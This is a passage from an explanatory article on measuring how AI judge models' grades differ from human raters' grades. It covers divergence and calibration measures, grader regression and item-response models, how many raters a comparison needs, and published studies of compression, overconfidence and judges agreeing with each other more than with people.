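The Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish Judge 1, which uses little of the scale, from Judge 2, which uses only its ends. The spread ratio does, but it would also equal 1 for many distributions that are very different from the human one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also distinguishes the two judges here, but it ignores the order of the grades, so a judge that turned every 3 into a 4 would get the same divergence as one that turned every 3 into a 5.

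Another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, is Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)). It is infinite when a judge never uses a grade that people use, as is the case for both judges here. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, which is finite for these judges. When only forced-choice ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the version with the human distribution as P, because it often led to better choices of judge than the other forced-choice measures did.

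The random shuffle ignores the responses but gets a perfect result on every measure in the table, because these measures compare only the overall distributions of grades, not which response got which grade. Researchers can avoid this by computing the divergence between the human grades and the judge's distribution for each response, then averaging across responses. This requires several human raters per response, while comparing overall distributions requires only one.

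### Matching grades to responses

*Correlation* does depend on which response got which grade. For paired grades J and H, it is

r = Σ (J − J̄)(H − H̄) / (n s_J s_H),

where J̄ and H̄ are the means, n is the number of responses and both standard deviations divide by n. The shuffled grades would have a correlation close to 0. If Judge 1 and Judge 2 both ranked the responses as consistently with people as their few grades allow, their correlations would be 0.89 and 0.85, which would make both look excellent. Like rank correlation, this measure can't detect compression, because the formula divides by the standard deviations.

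The average squared difference between the judge's grade and the human one shows how these properties fit together:

average (J − H)² = (J̄ − H̄)² + (s_J − s_H)² + 2 s_J s_H (1 − r)

The right-hand side adds up errors in the average, in the spread and in how well the grades line up. For Judge 1 at its best, the total is 0.8, of which about 0.61 comes from the spread. For Judge 2, the total is 1.2, mostly from grades that don't line up, because Judge 2 has to turn people's 3s into 1s or 5s. For the random shuffle, the total is 4, all from the last term.

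Probabilities need a different check. *Calibration error* measures whether events to which a judge gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. Researchers sort the judge's probabilities into bins and compute

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) |p_b − f_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n comparisons, p_b is the judge's average probability for response A in that bin, and f_b is how often people chose A.

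A judge's calibration error depends on whether its probabilities are compared with individual votes or majority verdicts. If 60% of people prefer A in every comparison and the judge always gives A a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.39 against individual votes and 0.01 against majority verdicts. A published calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

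Low calibration error can also hide large mistakes that cancel out. Suppose 90% of people prefer A in half of the comparisons and 30% do in the rest. A judge that predicts 60% for A every time has a calibration error of 0, because 60% of all votes go to A, but it is off by 30 percentage points on every comparison.

### Statistical models of graders

Instead of computing one number, researchers can fit a model that estimates the parts of each grade. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, propose a regression for this purpose. It assumes that each grade reflects a position φ on a hidden continuous scale:

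φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model that wrote the response) + β₃(item) + β₄(grader, item)

Cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divide the hidden scale into the visible grades, so that the log-odds of a grade of j or lower are cⱼ − φ. β₁ is leniency, β₃ is an item's tendency to get high grades, and β₄ is a grader's particular reaction to an item. The fit is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

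The researchers show why this is useful with simulated data. Krippendorff's α, a standard measure of agreement between several graders, is below zero, suggesting very poor agreement. But the regression shows a large difference in leniency between the people and the AI graders, and almost no interaction between graders and items. Once the researchers subtract the leniency, the estimated agreement rises substantially. The graders mostly agreed about which answers were better, which an agreement score alone couldn't have shown.

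An "item" in this example is a question, which each model answers 25 times, so β₄ measures how a grader tends to grade answers to that question. To separate a grader's response to one particular answer from noise, a researcher would still need to have that answer regraded. The cutpoints are the same for every grader, so β₁ can move a judge's grades up or down but can't squeeze them together. Judge 1 in the worked example would have a grader effect of zero, because its grades are symmetrical around the same average as people's. To detect compression, a researcher could give each grader its own cutpoints.

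*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) takes a related approach and provides confidence intervals and formal tests for several types of gap between AI judges and people.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and the researchers use it to separate a response's quality from the behaviour of the judge. The probability that response j gets a grade of at least k under prompt version p is

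P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θⱼ − β_pk))),

where θⱼ is the hidden quality of the response, β_pk is the quality at which a grade of k or higher becomes more likely than not, and α_p is how sharply the grades respond to quality.

The method first tests whether the judge is consistent enough to be worth comparing with people. The researchers introduce typos, line breaks and synonyms into the prompt and check whether the relationship between quality and grades stays stable. They also compute a reliability score,

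ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average uncertainty in θ̂),

where θ̂ is the estimated quality and the uncertainty is a variance. They treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

The researchers then compare the judges that pass with people. For each judge, they take the median estimated quality of the responses that got its highest grade, subtract the median for those that got its lowest, and divide the difference by the same difference for people. They also compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of estimated qualities, which they prefer to correlation and KL divergence.

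The breadth ratio and the spread ratio are easily confused, but they measure different things. Suppose the judges in the worked example rank the responses as people do, and quality follows a normal curve. Judge 1's top grade is a 4, which it gives to the best 20% of responses, the same ones people give a 5. Its breadth ratio is therefore 1, despite the compression. Judge 2 gives a 5 to the whole better half, including many responses only a little above average, so its breadth ratio is about 0.53. Their spread ratios were 0.45 and 1.41, so the judge with the higher breadth ratio has the lower spread ratio. The item-response method is designed to exclude differences in how judges use the numbers. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether a judge can recognise quality, but the compression still matters if training uses the raw numbers as rewards.

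### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

None of these measures has an obvious passing score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the *alternative annotator test*, which turns the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the people. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets the researchers tried.

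The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which large datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human grades for each item, swaps one of them for the model's grade, and tests whether agreement within the panel gets noticeably worse.

Both tests set a sensible standard, since people are also imperfect guides to what other people think. But neither requires a judge to reproduce the spread of human opinion. On a question that splits people 60/40, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, because it never gives the minority's answer. A pass is good evidence that a model can stand in for one rater, but not that 100 of its grades can stand in for those of 100 people. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified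 version of their test that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Small panels make people look more certain than they are. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the majority of the three will favour B 35% of the time. A judge that correctly gives A a probability of 0.6 will still differ from the panel's vote share by 23 percentage points on average.

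With only one rater per comparison, the average distance from the rater's choice is lower for an overconfident judge than for an accurate one. If 60% of raters prefer A, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 is off by 0.48 on average, while one that gives 0.99 is off by about 0.40 because it is almost exactly right whenever the rater picks A. Squared error ranks the two correctly, at 0.24 for the accurate judge and 0.39 for the overconfident one. Researchers with only one rater per item should therefore use squared error or a logarithmic loss.

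In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They then simulated two models. Model A drew its answers from the same probabilities as the human answers, while model B drew from a mixture of 70% human probabilities and 30% random ones. They looked for the smallest budget that could reliably show A was closer to people.

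The result depended heavily on the measure. The table gives the smallest successful budget for accuracy, which compares majority answers, and for *total variation*, which adds up the differences in each answer's share.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
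| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. For total variation, the best number was between 40 and 240. In a later article, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty of Google conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. The table supports this much more strongly for measures of the full distribution than for accuracy.

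The exact numbers are less reliable. Dividing the budgets by the number of raters per item leaves only one to eight items for total variation. That can work in a simulation where model B is equally noisy on every item, but a real judge may grade most responses well and a particular kind, such as medical advice, badly, and eight items could easily miss that. The job tweets had only five raters each, so any result with 240 raters per item is an extrapolation. The researchers haven't tested the designs on newly collected data, and their simulator doesn't cover models that output probabilities. The recommendation also depends on the statistical criterion. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead of the smallest p-value, the best number of raters per item was between one and eight.

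Even so, it is hard to dispute that estimating a distribution takes more raters than finding a majority. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be a better use of a fixed budget. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), suggests that the requirement may be higher still, because one person's leniency affects every item they grade. With mean absolute error as the measure, tracking raters across items raised the best number of ratings per item for the chatbot safety data from 40 to 100.

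### Averaged references

Averaging several people's grades cancels out much of their noise and many of their differences in view, which makes the average easier to predict than any one person. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for drawings by AI models, cites a dataset in which two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of only 0.39. The average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, by a standard formula:

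reliability of k ratings = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between two single ratings.

A judge exactly as good as one of these raters would have a correlation of 0.39 with any one person and about 0.57 with the average of eight people. A study that reported the 0.57 next to the human figure of 0.39 would make the judge look better than a human rater. The fair comparison is with the correlation between one person and the average of eight others, which would also be about 0.57.

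With these figures, the standard deviation of the eight-person averages is also only about 68% of that of single ratings. A judge whose grades have 68% of a typical person's spread would have a spread ratio of 1 against the averages and appear uncompressed. A judge that spreads its grades exactly as individuals do would have a ratio of about 1.46 and seem to exaggerate.

### Limits of the scale

A scale with a top and a bottom can create patterns that look like bias. Suppose a judge shares people's opinion of every response but is one point more generous. People's grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, because the judge can't give a 6. If people use each grade equally often, the spread ratio falls to 0.82. The judge also seems less generous on the best responses, although its standards haven't changed. The regression by Dubois and colleagues helps because its hidden scale has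 no top.

Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose a judge's errors are −1, 0 and +1 with equal probability, and any grade that would fall outside the 1–5 scale is moved to the nearest end. Responses that deserve a 5 then get 4.67 on average, and those that deserve a 1 get 1.33. The judge appears to avoid extreme grades, although it is only imprecise.

The same limits may explain part of the link between consistency and harm ratings in PluriHarms. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so raters who see a lot of harm could look more consistent for that reason alone.

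One way to test such an explanation is to look at grades far from the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this in a study of how prior scores affect judges' grades, which tended to fall. The falls looked larger near the top of the five-point scale. But among 60 combinations of model and task away from the top, 50 showed a fall and the average change was −0.23 points, so the ceiling couldn't fully explain the falls.

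## Differences in shape that studies have found

Judge models often use less of the grading scale than people do, but the same model can spread its grades more widely than people do if the prompt changes. Judge models can also agree with each other about as well as people agree with each other, but agree much less with people. How serious these differences are depends on what the grades are for and how much the people disagreed.

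### Bunching in the middle

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found compression in ratings of emotion, much as Zhang and colleagues did in grades for clock drawings. Four models rated 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset in which several people had rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on three scales: unpleasant to pleasant, calm to excited, and submissive to dominant. The ratings from one model, Qwen3-8B, had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34 on the three scales, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's ratings.

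Qwen had the smallest average error of the four models, at 0.41 points. GPT-5.4-mini was off by 0.51 points on average, but it was better at telling which sentences were more pleasant (its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.49 for Qwen's). Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen's low error to its compressed ratings rather than better judgement.

Compression can keep errors small, as it did when GPT-5-mini rated online workers from a single page. If a judge's average grade is right, its squared error is lowest when the ratio of its spread to people's equals its correlation with their grades. A judge with a correlation of 0.5, for example, makes the smallest errors when its grades are half as spread out as people's. Qwen's ratings of pleasantness were probably near that point. On the other two scales, its correlation with people was only about 0.19, so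 its ratings were too spread out to minimize error, even though they were less spread out than people's.

The same is true in a much larger comparison, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which tested 42 judges, 27 of them retrained or re-prompted versions of three of the others. Five judges graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people graded every answer. The judges' spread ratios were 0.69 for whether the answer did what the question asked, 0.73 for whether its language was natural, and 0.78 for whether the answer contained hallucinations. On a second set of answers, about health and in three languages, 14 judges had an average spread ratio of 0.44.

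In all of these cases, the judges' grades were more compressed than people's. But the judges' average correlations with a single person's grades were only 0.42, 0.21 and 0.24 on the everyday questions, and 0.09 on the health answers. With correlations this low, a developer who wants to predict one person's grade with the smallest squared error should compress the judges' grades further, while one who wants the grades to look like people's should spread them out.

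### Piling up at the top

Ratings of scientific papers show a different pattern. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with 3,910 human reviews, about four per paper. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is a small Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned on real reviews.

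Each model was run with a longer and a shorter prompt. The table gives the average rating, the spread ratio and the share of 8s for each, calculated from the published share of each rating on a 1-to-10 scale.

| Reviewer | Average rating (longer / shorter prompt) | Spread ratio (longer / shorter) | Share of 8s (longer / shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 | – | 10% |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 / 5.7 | 1.01 / 1.00 | 12 / 15% |
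| GPT-5 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 9 / 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.5 / 7.5 | 0.71 / 0.43 | 19 / 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 0.94 / 0.60 | 44 / 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 / 8.0 | 1.39 / 0.17 | 59 / 93% |

DeepSeek's ratings had the strangest distribution. With the shorter prompt, it gave nearly every paper an 8. With the longer one, it gave 59% of papers an 8 and 15% a 2, a rating people used about 1% of the time. Those 2s pushed its spread ratio well above 1. Żurawicki and colleagues describe the models' ratings as less variable than people's, which is wrong for DeepSeek with the longer prompt. The spread ratio alone would also be misleading, because a reader would conclude that DeepSeek distinguished between papers more than people did, when it gave most of them the same rating.

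With the shorter prompt, Qwen gave 36% of papers a 9, a rating that people almost never used. The distributions from GPT-5 and OpenReviewer were much closer to that of human ratings. With the longer prompt, about 5% of OpenReviewer's ratings and 11% of GPT-5's would have to change to match the human distribution, compared with 63% of DeepSeek's.

The human distribution mixes ratings from different scales, because the figures pool both conferences and all five years, and the scales changed over that time. NeurIPS switched to a scale from 1 to 6 in 2025, so a 4 that year was a better rating than a 4 the year before. This change affects about a tenth of the papers. It could explain some odd bumps in the distributions, but not why DeepSeek gave 93% of papers the same rating.

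A model can match the distribution of human ratings and still give high ratings to the wrong papers. To check for this, Żurawicki and colleagues added each model to the panel of human reviewers and recalculated Krippendorff's α. Human reviewers alone had an α of 0.34 at ICLR. Adding GPT-5 raised it to 0.36, while adding OpenReviewer lowered it to 0.32 and adding DeepSeek lowered it to 0.14. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, therefore agreed slightly better with people about individual papers than the fine-tuned OpenReviewer did, even though its distribution was less human. DeepSeek's low figure is harder to interpret, because a difference in leniency alone can lower α.

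GPT-5's results may partly reflect reviews it saw in training. At NeurIPS, adding it to the panel raised α by 0.036 for the 2021 papers and 0.077 for the 2022 papers, but made almost no difference for papers from 2023 onwards. The older reviews have been public for longer, so GPT-5 is more likely to have seen them. Even without these gains, it would still fit into a panel about as well as another person.

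OpenReviewer's distribution hardly changed between the two prompts, but Żurawicki and colleagues report that GPT-5 was the only model whose ratings of the same papers agreed meaningfully between them. Still, OpenReviewer's ratings must have had something to do with the papers, because adding it to four people lowered α only from 0.34 to 0.32. Adding a reviewer who gave the same mix of ratings at random would lower α to about 0.20.

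The comparison could also understate the differences between models and people, because some reviewers may have used a model to help produce their ratings. Żurawicki and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16.9% of reviews at leading AI conferences show signs of AI modification.

### The wrong degree of certainty

Reviewers at these conferences also state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave a 1 or 2 in 9% of reviews, a 3 in 33%, a 4 in 46% and a 5 in 12%. The models almost never went below 3. DeepSeek gave a 4 in 99% of reviews, and Qwen gave a 5 in 77% of reviews with the shorter prompt. GPT-5 gave a 3 in 27% of reviews with the shorter prompt but in only 3% with the longer one.

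Żurawicki and colleagues call this overconfidence because the models' average confidence was higher than people's. The word usually means being wrong more often than one's confidence implies, and the study doesn't test whether either group's confident ratings were more accurate. A person may report low confidence because the paper is outside their field, and a model that has read about every field might reasonably do so less often. But if a reviewer reports a confidence of 4 in 99% of cases, an editor can hardly use that score to tell which of its ratings to trust.

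Inoshita and colleagues looked at whether models are unsure about the same things as people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". The four models each answered 40 times per comment, at several temperatures, and the researchers treated the share of answers that included each label as the model's distribution. They used *entropy*, which is zero when every answer is the same, to measure how evenly people and models spread their answers across labels.

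The correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24. With so few annotators per comment, the human figures are noisy, so even a perfect judge would fall well short of 1. But RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on this dataset, reached 0.47, so the four models missed a lot of uncertainty that a model could predict. The low correlation shows that they were unsure about different comments from the ones that divided people, but it doesn't show that they were too sure overall.

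Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was also large, at 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa. Part of this divergence comes from the small panels. Suppose six emotions are equally common responses to a comment, and three annotators pick three different ones. A judge that gave each of the six a probability of one sixth would match the wider population exactly, but its divergence from the three annotators would be 0.31.

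The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. The correlation between the human and model shares was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, perhaps because grateful people write "thanks", but 0.06 to 0.18 for "realization". Three of the models reported disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, while Qwen overused "neutral" by 16 points.

Models were often more hesitant than people on questions about legal philosophy. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues had ten recent models read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed the text of the law or the purpose behind it. The models could pick either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training had answered the same questions, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time on average.

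The researchers sorted the mismatches between models and annotators into three kinds: the model and the annotator took opposite sides, the model hesitated where the annotator took a side, or the model took a side where the annotator hesitated. For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was hesitating where the annotator took a side. For the other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was taking the opposite side.

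This result means that the seven models must have chosen "Hard to Say" more often than the average annotator did. The number of times only the model chooses it, minus the number of times only the annotator does, equals the difference in how often they choose it. The sorting therefore doesn't explain the result, even though annotators who usually take a side give a model more chances to be the only one choosing "Hard to Say".

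A judge can give a hesitant answer with too much confidence, for example by assigning "Hard to Say" a probability of 0.99. A judge that has to choose between A and B can't express doubt in its answer, so the answer options may explain some of the difference between this study and findings of overconfidence. People might also feel some pressure to commit after studying a case for more than an hour, as these annotators did.

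All ten models chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. This is consistent with the weak correlations for emotions, because the average rate of "Hard to Say" answers can rise with disagreement across large groups of questions even if a model is a poor guide to any particular question.

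### Judges that agree with each other

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether agreement among AI judges is evidence that the judges are right. On the everyday questions, they compared agreement between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person. The five judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the graders assessed | Judge–judge correlation | Person–person correlation | Judge–person correlation | Estimated correlation between the shared parts |
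|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as well. If judges and people were all making noisy estimates of the same quality, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about

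√(r_JJ × r_HH) = √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.356,

where r_JJ and r_HH are the judge–judge and person–person correlations. The actual figure was 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.356 gives 0.58, which estimates how closely whatever the judges have in common matches whatever the people have in common. The last column applies this standard correction to each row. Noise in individual grades can't explain a value well below 1, so the judges apparently share something that people don't.

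Mukherjee and colleagues classify task quality as the only checkable criterion, because it covers whether an answer meets requirements that a grader can verify. The judges came much closer to people on this criterion, and their correlation with people was 88% of the correlation between people. That percentage slightly overstates the similarity, because the judges also agreed with each other more than people did. The corrected figure is 0.83, which still leaves some difference.

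The "geometry" in the paper's title is mostly another way to express these correlations. Take one grader's 1,182 grades, subtract their average from each, and treat the resulting list as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions. If r is the correlation between two graders, the angle between their arrows is

θ = arccos |r|.

A perfect correlation gives an angle of 0°, and no correlation gives 90°. The length of an arrow depends on how spread out the grades are, so doubling every grade makes the arrow longer without turning it. This helps show why fixing a judge's spread does not necessarily improve its agreement with people, but for a single criterion the angle adds no information beyond the correlation.

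To compare judges and people fairly, the researchers set aside one person at a time and compared that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the average angle was 75.4° for judges (a correlation of 0.25) and 64.4° for people (0.43). On task quality, it was 60.7° for judges (0.49) and 56.4° for people (0.55). Comparing the judges with the average of all three people would have given a correlation of 0.519 on task quality, misleadingly higher than the 0.474 between two individuals.

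Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest a way to predict where judges will do badly before running any of them. They compute the *dimensionality* of the human grades, which was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other two criteria. It is defined as (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the human grades along three independent directions. For three people with the same spread and the same correlation r between each pair, the λ are proportional to 1 + 2r, 1 − r and 1 − r, so

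dimensionality = 9 / ((1 + 2r)² + 2(1 − r)²) = 3 / (1 + 2r²).

Putting in the person–person correlations gives 2.07 for task quality and about 2.4 for the others, almost exactly the reported values. The measure is therefore close to a restatement of how well people agree. The prediction is essentially that judges match people better where people agree more with each other, which is useful to know but doesn't require any geometry.

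Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. On hallucinations, the average angle fell from 73.1° for one judge to 65.5° for the average of all five, still wider than the 63.8° for one person. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would get no closer than 64.6°. This is probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the improvement from each extra judge keeps shrinking by a constant factor. The usual formula for the correlation of an average of k judges is

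r_k = r₁ √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r_JJ)),

where r₁ is the correlation for one judge. It reproduces the measured angles for up to five judges to within half a degree and gives a limit of about 60.5°, so roughly eight to ten similar judges would do as well as one person. On linguistic acceptability, the limit is about 65°, close to the level of one person.

But matching one person is a weak result for an unlimited number of judges. By the same formula, an unlimited number of people would reach about 43° on hallucinations and 44° on linguistic acceptability. The researchers' broader point therefore still holds. Averaging removes each judge's peculiarities but keeps what all the judges share, including anything that people don't share with them.

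The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria is less secure, because it rests on a single checkable criterion. Mukherjee and colleagues count hallucinations as subjective, although it seems a grader could check whether an answer contains unsupported claims. The size of the effect also varied a lot between languages. The judge–judge correlation exceeded the judge–person correlation by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. The main correlations come from only five of the 42 judges, because most graded only the health answers.

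### Training that widened the spread

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training could make judges grade the health answers more like people do. They fine-tuned each of three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B) on human grades, 5,683 in all, and then trained it on human choices between pairs of answers. The test included none of the training questions.

| Stage | Spread ratio | Angle to human grades | Correlation with human grades |
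|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| After training on grades | 1.07 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| After training on grades and choices | 1.08 | 87.1° | 0.132 |

Training removed the compression entirely but hardly changed the angle. The researchers split the change in each judge's grades into a stretching of its original grades, a turn towards the human grades, and everything else. The turn accounted for at most 3.5% of the squared change.

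The wider spread may have made the grades worse. If we ignore any difference in averages, the squared-error formula applied to these figures implies that the average squared error rose from about 1.05 to about 1.88 times the variance of the human grades. A judge that gave every answer the average human grade would have an average squared error equal to that variance. A developer who looked only at the spread ratio would think the training had worked almost perfectly.

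Training may still be able to change which answers a judge prefers. The angle covers all four grading criteria together and records the direction in which the judge and people are furthest apart, so it can miss improvements elsewhere. The correlation also rose by more than half, although from a very low level.

The other reason is that nobody knows how well people agreed on these answers. The dataset merges the grades of 15 people without recording who gave which, so there is no correlation between people to compare with. If people barely agreed, a judge had little to learn from their grades, and even an ideal judge would have a wide angle. The everyday questions had three identifiable raters each, but the researchers didn't test any trained judges on them.

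Showing Sarvam-M up to three human-graded answers per criterion, without training it, raised its correlation from 0.106 to 0.184. The best trained version, which also had human-graded examples in its prompt, reached the same correlation. Rescaling a trained judge's grades to fit human ones never produced a correlation this high.

### Is the disagreement confined to divisive texts?

One reassuring interpretation is that models mostly disagree with people about texts on which people disagree with each other. Consistent with this, the five questions on which Zheng and colleagues' annotators agreed most (76% to 81% of the time) were also the five on which the models agreed most with the annotators (75% to 79%). Inoshita and colleagues likewise found that models diverged more from people when the annotators agreed less with each other.

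Some of this drop in agreement on divisive texts is inevitable, even for an excellent judge. When three annotators split two to one, a model can agree with at most two of them. When they give three different answers to a question with three options, the model agrees with exactly one of them, whichever option it picks. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a model shares people's standards.

It is also compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges share something people don't. Suppose that people are unanimous on 50 texts and split 60/40 on another 50. Every judge gives the unanimous answer on the first 50. On the rest, all the judges follow one rule unrelated to the majority's preference, and they agree with a random person half the time. On average, two people then agree on 76% of texts, a judge and a person on 75%, and two judges on 100%. The judges disagree with people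 only on the divisive texts, and about as often as people disagree with each other, but they still apply a rule that people don't share.

Inoshita and colleagues found that on comments every annotator had labelled with the same emotion, the four models had a divergence of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa. So for emotions, models and people differ even on texts that people agree about. But the models could list several emotions per comment, and a model that always gave the annotators' label plus one other would have a divergence of 0.31 without ever missing the emotion that people saw. Three annotators can also agree by chance about a comment that would divide a larger group.

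Mukherjee and colleagues report agreement by criterion, not by how much people disagreed about each answer, so their figures can't show whether disagreement among people explains why the judges grade chatbot responses differently. A better test would have many people grade each response, then compare the judges with them only on responses where nearly everyone agrees. If the judges still differed from people on those responses, disagreement among people couldn't be the explanation.

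## Telling a different standard from a faulty judge

When an AI judge disagrees with a grade that nearly everyone agrees on, it may have made a mistake, or it may give some quality more weight than people do. The grades alone rarely show which. There are four common explanations, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | The judge ranks responses as people do but gives different numbers | Rescale the judge's grades to fit people's |
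| Failure to tell responses apart | Grades change between runs or with the order of responses, or the judge misses errors that anyone could verify | Regrade, swap the order and plant errors |
| Different criterion weights | The judge and people agree about each quality but disagree overall when qualities conflict | Estimate the weights and predict new choices |
| Reliance on cues nobody endorses | Grades change with a feature, such as length, that people say shouldn't count | Edit one feature at a time |

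Several of these can be true of the same judge, and each test can mislead.

### Rescaling, regrading and editing

To test for a difference in scale use, a developer fits an increasing function that brings the judge's grades as close as possible to people's on half of the responses, for example by turning every 8 into a 6 and every 9 into an 8, then applies it to the rest. If the remaining gap is no larger than the gap between two people's grades, scale use is enough to explain the mismatch. But an increasing function never reverses a ranking, so a difference in scale use can't explain why a judge firmly prefers response A when people firmly prefer response B. The function can't separate ties either, so it is nearly useless for a judge that gives 93% of papers an 8, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

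Without this step, compression can look like *self-bias*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) say that earlier studies often confused self-bias with real differences in quality, or wrongly assumed that models and people distribute their ratings in the same way. Suppose people give a judge's own responses an average of 4 and its rivals' responses an average of 8, while the judge halves every grade's distance from 6. The judge's averages are then 5 and 7. Compared with people, it seems to favour itself by two points, although it compresses every grade in the same way.

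Regrading and order swaps reveal random errors and position bias, but a judge can also be consistently wrong. One that can't follow a proof might grade the layout instead and give the same grade every time. A developer can test for this by adding an error to a correct proof and asking for two grades, one for accuracy and one overall. If the accuracy grade doesn't fall, the judge probably missed the error. If it falls but the overall grade barely moves, the judge detected the error but gave it little weight.

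A judge may also detect a fault in a response when given one prompt and miss it when given another. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot response that encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole OpenAI Model Spec, a long document that includes the same rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Someone who saw only the verdicts on the full document might conclude that the judge gives little weight to medical caution, even though it applies the rule strictly when checking it alone. Further training and clearer rules helped, but asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

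To find out whether a judge relies on an unwanted cue, researchers change the cue and try to keep everything else the same, which is often difficult. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had language models choose between pairs of people, such as job candidates, then swapped the gender labels on the same profiles. In decisions with a favourable outcome, most models picked women slightly more often. Removing the gender field reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender. Edits to chatbot responses have similar problems. Padding a response makes it longer but also less concise, and people may reasonably care about that, so they should grade the edited versions too.

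A judge that favours long responses could be faulty, or it could be giving unusually high weight to thoroughness. Asking people whether length should count when the content is the same would help settle which, by showing whether anyone endorses length as a cue.

### When qualities conflict

Two careful graders can see the same qualities in a response and still disagree because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose both give response A a 9 for accuracy and a 3 for warmth, and response B a 4 for accuracy and a 9 for warmth.

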